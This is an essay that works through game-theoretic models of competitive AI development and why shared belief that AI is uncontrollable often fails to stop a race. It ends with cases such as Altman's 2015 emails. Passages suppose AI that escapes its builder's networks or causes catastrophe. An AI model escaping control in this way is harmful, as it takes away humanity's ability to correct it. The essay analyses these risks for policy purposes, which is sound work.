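*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). (In the earlier calculations, c stood for believed controllability.) Because precautions slow a team down, its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

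A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins. One with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, like a government that thinks an AI obeying the enemy would be as bad as an AI killing everyone.

Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. If μ is small, a team can win mainly by taking risks.

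In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, since organisations know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. They look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no player could improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

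- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and letting a rival win is worth (1 − e)s, so the gain is e × s × ε/μ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium, the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en) and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

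With two teams and μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 0.5. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, although both would get 0.5 if they took full precautions. They don't, because either team could gain by being slightly less careful than a fully careful rival. With five teams, the risk rises to 0.8. If the two teams' enmity were 0.5 instead of 1, both would take full precautions.

### Doubt that changes nothing

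Armstrong and colleagues assume that full precautions always work, but many people who warn about loss of control would disagree. Suppose instead that full precautions work only with probability q, that every team agrees on q, and that a team with safety s succeeds with probability q × s. Then q is the teams' shared belief about how controllable the AI would be with full precautions.

*Racing to the precipice* doesn't include this case, but its method extends to it. The gain from cutting safety by ε becomes q × e × s × ε/μ, because winning is worth less if the AI may escape anyway. The loss becomes q × ε/n, because the team has a smaller chance of success to lose. The gain and the loss both contain q, so it cancels, and the equilibrium is still s = μ/(en).

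In the example with two teams, s is therefore 0.5 whatever q is. The risk of disaster is 50% if q is 1, 75% if q is 0.5, and 95% if q is 0.1. Teams that are almost certain the AI will destroy them take the same precautions as teams that believe full precautions would make it perfectly safe.

A published extension of the model contains a similar result. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by the winner to give away part of its profits. They find that a factor which reduces the winner's and losers' payoffs in the same proportion doesn't affect how competitors behave. (The promise does make the race safer, but by shrinking the difference between winning and losing.)

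Shared doubt has no effect because every choice in the model ends with some team building the AI. No team can decline to build, and even if one could, the others would still build the AI. A team that has lost all confidence in controlling the AI can only choose how carefully to race. Its doubt lowers the value of winning by the same proportion whether it races carefully or carelessly.

Doubt about shortcuts has a different effect. Suppose the chance of success is s², so that half-measures work only a quarter of the time, while full precautions always work. The same calculation now gives s = 2μ/(en), and the two teams in the example take full precautions. Scientists would therefore make this race safer by persuading the teams that careless development is deadly, but persuading them that even careful development will probably fail would have no effect.

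Disagreement about q can also make teams less careful. Suppose two teams, with μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, would both take full precautions if they agreed on q. If each instead thinks that, with equal precautions, its rival would be only half as likely as itself to control the AI, then a rival's victory looks less attractive to each team. This has the same effect as extra enmity, and s falls to about 0.67.

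### Adding the option not to build

People who think that an AI race is unstoppable often call it a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. They argue that each country does better by building superintelligence whether or not its rival builds it, even though both would be better off if neither did.

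*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by someone who teaches philosophy, argues that the race is more likely to be a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will too, and the rabbit if not. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both cooperate and one in which neither does.

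In the post's model, each of two countries chooses whether to build or hold back. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets W and the loser gets −W. If the winner loses control of its AI, both countries get D, a large negative number. If neither builds, both get 0.

Let p be the chance that the winner loses control. If the rival holds back, a country that builds can expect (1 − p)W − p|D|, and a country that also holds back gets 0. Holding back is therefore better when

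p > W/(W + |D|).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable once p is above 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. The writer Hunter Ash argued that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", but with these payoffs that is true only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

This is the condition from the one-actor calculation in another form, because a country whose rival holds back is in effect deciding alone.

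A commenter objected that the benefit of winning might be greater than the harm of doom. Someone who would otherwise die of old age might see superintelligence as a chance to live more or less forever. If the benefit is twice as large as the harm, restraint is stable only when p is above 67%.

Crossing the threshold makes restraint stable but doesn't guarantee it. If the rival builds, a country that also builds has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of −p|D|, while one that holds back has an expected payoff of −(1 − p)W − p|D|. Building is better as long as there is any chance of control, so a country that is sure its rival will build should build too, even if it puts the chance of doom at 99%.

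The post doesn't calculate how much trust restraint requires, but its payoffs imply that a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is higher than (1 − p)W/(p|D|). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the country needs to be certain that its rival will hold back when p is 10%, but only 44% confident when p is 20% and 11% confident when p is 50%. Shared pessimism therefore reduces the trust needed, whereas it had no effect in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The trust dilemma in Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing has the same structure.

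One confident government can still lead both to build. Suppose government A puts p at 5% and government B puts it at 30%, and both think doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. A expects to gain 0.5W by building if B holds back, so A will build whatever B does. B would like both to hold back, but it can see that A won't, so it builds too.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gets a similar result from a model in which players choose how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions give a player a better chance of winning, but the loosest restrictions any player chooses determine the risk of catastrophe. In every pure-strategy equilibrium, all players choose the same restrictions. Which levels are possible depends only on the most reckless player, the one who values victory most compared with avoiding catastrophe. Polborn's players agree about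 the risk but differ in what they value. When the risk is small, however, a player who thinks catastrophe half as likely as the others do behaves much like one who values victory twice as much, so the most confident player could determine the possible levels in the same way.

The post also assumes that only the winner's AI can escape. Its author notes in the comments that restraint becomes more attractive if a loser's AI can cause doom too. Suppose both AIs get built, each has an independent chance p of escaping, and either escape would be fatal. A country that builds then adds a second danger to the one its rival has created. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the country does better to hold back whenever p is above about 11%, even if it knows its rival will build, so it hardly needs to trust its rival.

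The pattern is similar when players can change speed as they go. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, both racing and restraint are equilibria when it is intermediate, and restraint is the only equilibrium when it is high.

### Pausing and perhaps still winning

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. A safe victory is worth 1. The other quantities are:

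- W, the winner's advantage. A state that loses to a safe AI gets 1 − W, so W does much the same work as enmity.
- C, the cost of an uncontrolled AI, compared with a prize of 1. It can be larger than 1.
- s, the chance that a racing state's AI is safe. Roussel and colleagues set it at 0.85, based on surveys of experts. A state that pauses has a safety of 1.
- σ, or uncertainty, which measures how far luck can overcome a difference in capability or speed.

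Racing makes a state faster than one that pauses, by an amount B = (1 − s)/σ. With s at 0.85 and σ at 0.1, B is 1.5, and a state that races against an equally capable state that pauses has an 82% chance of winning instead of 50%.

C and the capability gap determine which of four "strategic worlds" the states are in. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both to race. In Trust, it is stable for both to race or for both to pause, as in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the stronger state pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the weaker one races because this is its best chance of catching up.

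With W at 1 and the values of s and σ above, the formulas put two equally capable states in Preemption if C is below about 1.6, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony if it is above 8.9. Subversion is possible only when one state is more capable than the other. If the stronger state would win 88% of the time when both followed the same policy, the states are in Subversion when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

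The effect of believed controllability depends on s, the chance that a state could control an AI it had built in a hurry. For equally capable states with W at 1, pausing pays when C is above

- (1 − exp(−B)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1, if the rival pauses;
- s(exp(B) − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1, if the rival races.

With B fixed at 1.5, the thresholds are:

| Chance of controlling a hurried AI (s) | C above which pausing pays if the rival pauses | C above which pausing pays if the rival races |
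|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.85 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.95 | 6.8 | 32 |

A state that expects only a 50% chance of controlling an AI it builds in a hurry should match a rival's pause, even if a disaster would do no harm beyond losing it the prize. If it raced, it would win 82% of the time but end up with a safe AI only 41% of the time, compared with 50% if it paused. A state that is 95% confident of control should match the pause only if it thinks a disaster would be nearly seven times as bad as winning would be good.

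These figures assume that B is fixed. In the paper, B rises as s falls, because a state that takes fewer precautions also moves faster. This makes a more dangerous race harder to leave. With σ at 0.1 and s at 0.5, B is 5 instead of 1.5, and the threshold against a racing rival is about 73 instead of 0.7. A state that pauses then has less than a 1% chance of winning, so its caution hardly ever makes a difference, and the rival will almost certainly win with its reckless AI. At s = 0.95, B is 0.5 and the threshold is only about 5.

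Which version applies depends on why s is low. If a warning convinces a government that its existing plans are more dangerous than it thought, B should stay the same, because the plans don't become any faster. If s falls because both sides have decided to skip more tests, B should rise. Warnings about loss of control are mostly of the first kind, where losing confidence makes a pause more attractive.

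Under these formulas, a warning can also backfire. Suppose two equally capable governments both have W at 0.7, C at 1 and s at 0.85, with B at 1.5. A mutual pause is stable, because it requires only that C exceed about 0.8. Then a warning convinces them that superintelligence would be more decisive and more dangerous, raising W to 1 and C to 1.5. C must now exceed 1.6, so the pause is no longer stable. If the warning had also lowered s to 0.8, C would have needed to exceed only about 0.9, and the pause would have remained stable.

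Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control, C, has been rising. They cite opinion polls, the new government institutes for AI safety, and open letters, including one from 2023 that called for a six-month pause and gathered more than 30,000 signatures. This is reasonable evidence about C among scientists and the public, but weaker evidence about C among heads of government. We can also learn little about s from it. If a government became more confident in its own engineers and its s rose from 0.85 to 0.95, C would need to rise from 1.6 to 6.8 before the government would match a pause.

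To "pause" in the model is to build slowly, with precautions that always work, which is also less than a moratorium. A state that pauses can still win the race, and one of the two states always wins. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but their formulas leave no chance that nobody builds it.

If even those precautions worked only with probability q, and hurried ones with probability q × s, then q would cancel from both thresholds, as it does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The model's prediction of whether two governments would race or pause would therefore stay the same even if both became convinced that nobody could control superintelligence, no matter how long they spent on it.

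### A prisoner's dilemma only when the risk is small

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating. The model assumes that one of them will build it. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss when AGI arrives.

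Despite the report's title, a prisoner's dilemma is only one of its two possible results. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (payoff for being first − payoff for being second) > shared cost.

Otherwise it is a stag hunt, a coordination game in which both countries can keep to the baseline pace if each expects the other to. Suppose x is 0.3 and being first is worth 10 more than being second. Accelerating alone gains a country 0.2 × 10 = 2. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20 and acceleration adds 5 percentage points to its probability, the expected loss is 1 and both countries accelerate. If it adds 15 points, the expected loss is 3 and both can keep to the baseline pace.

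Beliefs about control matter here because the loss arises only if somebody accelerates. If AGI brought an additional loss that was the same at either pace, it would lower every payoff equally and leave the players' choices unchanged. A government can therefore shift this game towards cooperation by showing that speed adds danger, but not by showing that AGI would be equally dangerous at any pace.

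If a country's rival is already accelerating, the country will suffer the shared harm from acceleration anyway, so it might as well try to be first, even if that harm is very large. This is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification and common knowledge of the risks so strongly. Washington and Beijing each have to fear AGI, know that the other fears it too, and be able to check that the other is holding back.

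They assume that both countries assess the risks and benefits in the same way, and suggest studying differences in perception in later work. Roussel and colleagues similarly treat C as an objective quantity and leave beliefs about it to future work. Neither model can represent the stag hunt example above, where one government is confident and the other is frightened, although real governments may well differ in this way.

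### Information about the rival and information about the danger

In *Racing to the precipice*, better information makes a race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if everyone knows every team's. A team has a reason to take more risk if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and can see a rival just behind it.

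*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) shows that the harm from public information depends on how decisive the race is. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, but this model lets luck play a part. It defines decisiveness as how strongly a small lead in performance affects the chance of winning (the inverse of σ in the model by Roussel and colleagues). If public information reveals that the two states are far apart in capability, they compete less. If it reveals that they are close, they cut corners. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information. A state that knows neither side's capability is always at least as safe as one that knows only its own.

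Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would give up. American officials couldn't check the claim, believed they were behind, and built missiles quickly. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, compared with their own 40.

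All of this information is about capabilities, not whether anyone could control the technology. The states in this model can't stay out of the race either. If full precautions worked only with a shared probability q, q would cancel here too. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a later model should let states stay out, since most countries have never had a nuclear weapons programme.

They do find that states take at least as many precautions, and usually more, when a disaster would be costlier. The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows why a costlier disaster has a different effect from a likelier one. If winning is worth 1, a rival's success 0 and a disaster −1, then a rival's success is halfway between victory and disaster. This corresponds to an enmity of 0.5, at which two teams with μ at 1 take full precautions. A scientist who persuades both sides that catastrophe would be much worse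 than defeat can therefore make a race safer, even if no one can leave it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. States then take fewer precautions, because part of the danger comes from a rival whose behaviour they can't change. In the no-information case, if the two sides matter equally and each regards the other's success as no better than disaster, both take half the precautions they otherwise would. In the stag hunt, by contrast, dangerous AI on both sides gave each country a stronger reason not to build, because a country could stay out, which it can't do in these races.

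### When belief in control decides the outcome

The models use different payoffs, but a common loss of confidence affects the race only if some choice lets the players avoid the danger they have become pessimistic about:

| Model | Alternative to racing at full speed | Effect if all agree that even full precautions would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Race more carefully | None |
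| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Race more carefully | None |
| Roussel and colleagues | Build slowly and perhaps still win | None |
| Abraham and colleagues | Build at the baseline pace | None, if it adds the same cost at either pace |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Don't build | Can make mutual restraint stable |

Beliefs about whether AI can be controlled determine whether there is a race only if it is possible that nobody builds the AI. Each side must also think the other is likely enough to hold back, unless a second AI would add so much danger that holding back is better even if the other side builds. Finally, even the most confident player must doubt that it can keep control, since one government that expects to keep control can start a race that the others then join.

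If somebody is going to build the AI regardless, a government's beliefs about control matter only when they make one of its options look better than another. It will race more carefully if it thinks haste makes the AI much harder to control, and often less carefully if it thinks its rival would be worse at controlling the AI. But believing that nobody could control the AI, however careful they were, gives it no reason to race differently.

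The assumption that somebody will build the AI regardless is therefore at least as important as any estimate of the risk. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because each side would be too tempted to break out and race ahead. Doubts about control would favour stopping only if nobody else built the AI, and a reader who agrees with him has already ruled that out. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that with enough competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

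## Why belief in danger does not always stop a race

A firm that expects AI to hurt it may still do better by building that AI first if a rival's AI would hurt it just as badly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the hurdle to racing into three parts: discounting of the future, a danger that falls on everyone, and the contest with rivals. The last two can keep a race going even among people who all believe the AI is dangerous.

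### When disaster strikes winner and loser alike

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that are each able to deploy AGI. Deploying it costs I. With probability π the AI stays under control and is worth V, of which the loser gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each state D. The expected payoffs are:

- for moving first, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I;
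- for moving second, SπV − (1 − π)D.

A disaster caused by the leader also harms the follower, so the expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs and cancels when a state compares them. Moving first is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose I = 1, V = 50, D = 100 and π = 0.5, and the loser gets nothing. Moving first is worth 25 − 50 − 1 = −26, and moving second is worth −50. If D is 1,000 instead, moving first is worth −476 and moving second is worth −500. Moving first is better by 24 in both cases.

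A state that could walk away with a payoff of 0 would deploy only if V were above 102 when D is 100, or above 1,002 when D is 1,000. If a rival is about to deploy, the threshold is 2 in both cases. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds for a given D the "suicide region", where states deploy although they expect to lose by it. A larger D widens this region, so states expect to lose by a larger share of their deployments, even though they are no more willing to deploy.

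The chance of control, π, does not cancel, so if it falls from 50% to 5%, the threshold rises from 2 to 20, still well below 50. The states stop only when π is below 2%, and they stop because the prize no longer covers the cost of deployment, not because they fear what an uncontrolled AI would do.

In Tan's model, π also grows with time spent on safety research. If it grows at a rate that would bring it to 63% after ten years, and V is 50, each state wants to deploy as soon as π reaches 2%, which takes about ten weeks. If the states are equally likely to be first, each then expects a payoff of −98, compared with about −21 if both waited the ten years. Tan compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting to later research, so the model can't be used to determine whether two states might find a way to wait.

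The model's most important assumption is that the rival will deploy if you don't. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire survives. Waiting is then worth 0, so D returns to the comparison and the threshold in the example is 102 again. The same would be true of the AI race if a state that held back could count on its rival to hold back too. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they don't change the payoffs. But the model has no payoff for a world in which nobody deploys, so it gives little reason to expect a pause to fail. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds that adding cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

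The cancellation also requires a disaster that harms both states equally, such as one that spares nobody. An AI that escapes starts out inside its builder's networks, so a rival on another continent might have time to disconnect. If the rival would suffer only half as much as the builder, moving second in the example is worth −25, compared with −26 for moving first, so the state waits. In this model, a warning that AI will ruin whoever builds it therefore deters building it better than a warning that it will kill everyone.

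A law could impose a similar private cost. Tan suggests that developers post a large deposit and forfeit it if they deploy AGI without independent safety certification. The penalty has to come before the disaster, since nobody could collect it after an extinction. In the example, an expected penalty of a little over 24 would make a state wait. Making a state as cautious as someone who cared equally about both states would require a liability of 2D for an unsafe AI, and Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. The proposal is more practical for disasters that people would survive. It would still need an authority able to collect from the US or Chinese government.

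The other remedy is to share the prize. With an even split, neither state gains by being first. The split has to be nearly even, though, because deployment costs so little compared with the prize. In the example, the loser must get at least 48%. A much smaller share could be enough for governments that, unlike Tan's states, care less about each additional unit of wealth.

### Firms that can slow down

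Tan's states make one irreversible choice, but developers can also speed up, slow down and watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that do so in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g. There is no danger unless the leading firm is above the threshold, when a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks, more slowly, as its rival's capability grows.

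Firms that pace each other advance side by side along the threshold at speed g. If one is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may slow down or pause until it does.

An example with invented numbers shows why pacing can be stable and still fail to happen. Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed adds 20% a year to its profits, its rival's progress at full speed takes away 10%, and g is 0.5. Each firm's profits then grow by about 10% a year if both race and about 5% if both pace. Pacing therefore lowers each firm's growth by 5 percentage points, and both prefer it if racing carries a risk of disaster above 5% a year.

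A firm has less reason to slow down if its rival will race regardless. If it halves its own speed, it loses 10 points of growth, and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. It would slow down only if the annual risk were above 10% and it were ahead, since the danger depends on the leader's capability.

When the risk is between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Two firms that agree on a risk of 8% would both rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Persuading both firms that the risk is 9% instead of 6% might change nothing, because each firm's choice would still depend on what it expects the other to do.

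The choice between racing and slowing down can be very close. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead is exactly at the safety threshold, and its rival will race whatever happens. The firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate if it slows down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it races immediately, so it races. It would have slowed down if the rival had been willing to pace after catching up.

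Pacing is easier to sustain when the danger is greater. Patience also helps if the danger grows as the firms get further ahead of safety. Faster safety research helps too, because it brings the safe speed closer to full speed. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries in the example fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. If g were close to zero, they would be about 10% and 20%. A warning that nobody is making progress on control could therefore make pacing harder to sustain, since pacing would mean almost stopping.

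Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that keeps new models private can race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds. With the original numbers and a discount rate of 15% a year, firms can sustain pacing at a risk of 5.5% only if progress is hidden for about a year or less. At a risk of 7%, they can tolerate a delay of nearly five years, and above 10% they can tolerate any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, working inside the companies, could shorten the delay.

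Whether rivals stop depends on trust as well as monitoring. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop but never restart. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which a firm would stop once its rival had, because whichever stops there knows the other will follow. If they learn of a stop too slowly, both may keep going until disaster is certain. They do so in every equilibrium if each thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can at first do harm, because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

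These results are more hopeful than Tan's, but they require both firms to know and agree on how dangerous the technology is, because one confident firm can still start a race.

### Better us than them

Some developers who fear AI give a simpler reason for building it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls the company's position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

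The bet changes what an actor has to compare. An actor with no rivals needed to be about 83% confident of control when losing control was five times as bad as winning was good. An actor that expects someone else to build the AI compares its own chance of keeping control with the rival's. Suppose it gives itself a 40% chance and the rival 20%, and that a future under the rival's controlled AI is worth 0 to it:

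| What happens | Calculation | Value to the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | – | 0 |
| The actor builds | 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 5 | −2.6 |
| The rival builds | 0.2 × 0 − 0.8 × 5 | −4 |

The actor thinks its own AI will probably cause a catastrophe, but it builds anyway because −2.6 is better than −4. It should build whenever it thinks the rival is more than 65% likely to build otherwise.

In this comparison, a worse catastrophe gives the actor more reason to race. If losing control were 50 times as bad as winning was good, building would be worth −29.6 and letting the rival build −40, so the advantage of building would grow from 1.4 to 10.4. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium" and infers that a small AI disaster could speed up a race between developers who each trust themselves more than the other. The premium can be negative if an actor thinks its rival is more careful, which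 gives it some reason to let the rival win.

Few actors seem to think this. According to Tan, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have each justified their company's pace by its superior approach to safety, but they can't all be running the safest company. Suppose two rivals each put their own chance of developing AI safely at 40% and the other's at 20%, when the truth is 30% for both. Each is then racing because of a safety advantage it doesn't have.

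The argument also assumes that joining the race does not change anyone's chances. Suppose a close race makes both sides hurry and halves their chances, to 20% and 10%, and that each is equally likely to win. The actor's expected value from racing is then 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.8 × 5) + 0.5 × (−0.9 × 5) = −4.15. The actor would have done slightly better by letting the rival work at its own speed.

"Better us than them" is a reason not to stop alone, but not a reason to refuse a joint stop. If the rival would hold back too, the actor gets −2.6 by building and 0 by holding back, so it should hold back. Each side can think itself better than the other and still agree that nobody should build. It also doesn't matter how unpleasant life under the rival would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the loser's payoff doesn't affect the level of risk at which mutual restraint becomes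 stable, because nobody loses if nobody builds.

The option is hard to make credible. Hunter Ash, whose argument the post answers, observes that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, whereas making AGI and "firing" it are the same action. A country that kept its promise and discovered too late that its rival had not would have nothing to retaliate with. Inspectors would therefore have to find a breach while there was still time to respond.

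Some of the people making these decisions say they would favor a mutual pause. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to Fudenberg and Koh, someone asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer it as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Such statements are easy to make when nobody expects the condition to be met, but they suggest that both men would rather not race and don't believe the others will stop.

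### The most confident builder

A race with many possible builders has a further problem, even if all of them are cautious and want what is best for everyone. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can act alone and each judges independently whether the action would do good. The action happens if even one member thinks it would, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate of its value, which is usually too high. In 1859, for example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia, and one landowner who thought a few could do little harm released them.

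Suppose five developers put the chance of controlling superintelligence at 45%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 85%, and each would build only if its own estimate were above 83%. Four of them think building would be a terrible mistake, but the fifth builds because it expects a small gain. If the average estimate of 62% is right, the expected value of building is 6 × 0.62 − 5 = −1.28.

The other four may not stay out for long. The developer at 65% would never have started a race, but now that someone else is building, it may well think it would be better at keeping control than an overconfident rival.

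Adding builders makes a mistake more likely. Suppose the project's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error in each builder's estimate. One builder would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four builders, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with twenty it is about 97%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms in their model race at an expected loss once there are enough of them, and that consolidation can improve matters in some conditions.

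People who conclude that nobody can control superintelligence are less likely to found a company to build it, so AI developers are also a biased sample of those who have considered the question. Bostrom and colleagues mention a similar problem with holding a vote among everyone able to take a given action, since people who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the ability.

One objection is that acting alone has often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman as examples, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that a general rule of conformity might have made history worse. But Semmelweis would only have wasted some of doctors' time if he had been wrong about handwashing, while someone who is wrong about controlling a superintelligence may be unable to correct the mistake.

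A commenter on the same post made a better objection: the argument assumes everyone is acting for the common good. AI developers and governments want different things. Without that assumption, it no longer follows that too many people will act, as judged by standards they all share. But the most confident builder still tends to go first.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The group's members could share their evidence. Each could also ask what it would believe if it knew that its own estimate was the highest, as a sensible bidder at an auction does. The developer at 85% would then lower its estimate, and even a slight reduction would be enough to make it hold back. Alternatively, the group could vote, and the five developers would reject the project by four to one. Letting any one of them veto the project would have the opposite fault, because the developer with the lowest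 estimate, 45%, would decide.

This sort of restraint has precedents. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which they did until a conference at Asilomar settled on guidelines in February 1975. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that institutions often limit the curse without anyone having to reason perfectly. For example, a single city could probably afford to cool the planet with sulphates, but it would be very unlikely to do so if the rest of the world objected. He argues that future AI lacks this protection because it is a new technology with little regulation and a small chance of an extreme disaster.

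A vote also works only if the losers accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a project to change the climate, one of which intends to go ahead whatever the result. Among the five AI developers, the one at 85% is the most likely to do this, because it sees the least need for an agreement. The other four would need to be able to monitor its work and penalize it if it continued.

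## Cases where the inference was drawn, and cases where it was not

The five developers who voted on building superintelligence were invented, but real people have faced the same decision, and some of their emails, speeches and reports are public. In each case it helps to ask whether the speaker thought AI would be overwhelmingly powerful, whether they assumed that someone could control it, and whether they cited warnings of catastrophe as a source. Someone who believes that AI will be that powerful and that people can control it already holds most of the premises of the controller inference. There is little reason to think the warnings contributed to that inference unless the speaker also cites them.

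### A Manhattan Project for AI

In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in a blog post called *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought it might wipe people out without malice, while pursuing some other goal, and that surviving the technology might not be possible. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic.

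Three months later Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI.

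That email doesn't mention control, but Altman assumed it in one from June 2015. He proposed that a foundation own the first general AI and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide, and he suggested Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. This plan could work only if the AI did what the five decided. Altman wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement", but he also planned to hold back a public letter about regulation until the project was under way.

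Altman is the clearest case of someone who took seriously the warning that AI could overpower humanity and then set out to build such an AI. He argued that someone would build it and that Google was the wrong company to do so, the same argument Anthropic later called a calculated bet. He did not reason that building it would let him rule the world.

He had also heard the opposite advice. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* that they told Altman and Musk, before the two founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger.

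OpenAI launched in December 2015 with a plan to spread AI as widely as possible. Altman explained that if a "Dr. Evil" got hold of a powerful AI, many other AIs would contain it, much as the decent majority of people contain the occasional criminal. The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He compared the plan to ending the nuclear monopoly by sending every household instructions for a cheap bomb that usually explodes on the workbench if the builder makes a mistake. He complained that everyone was discussing who would "use" a superhuman intelligence "as if it were a microwave", and thought we should be relieved if anyone, even Dr. Evil, could control one.

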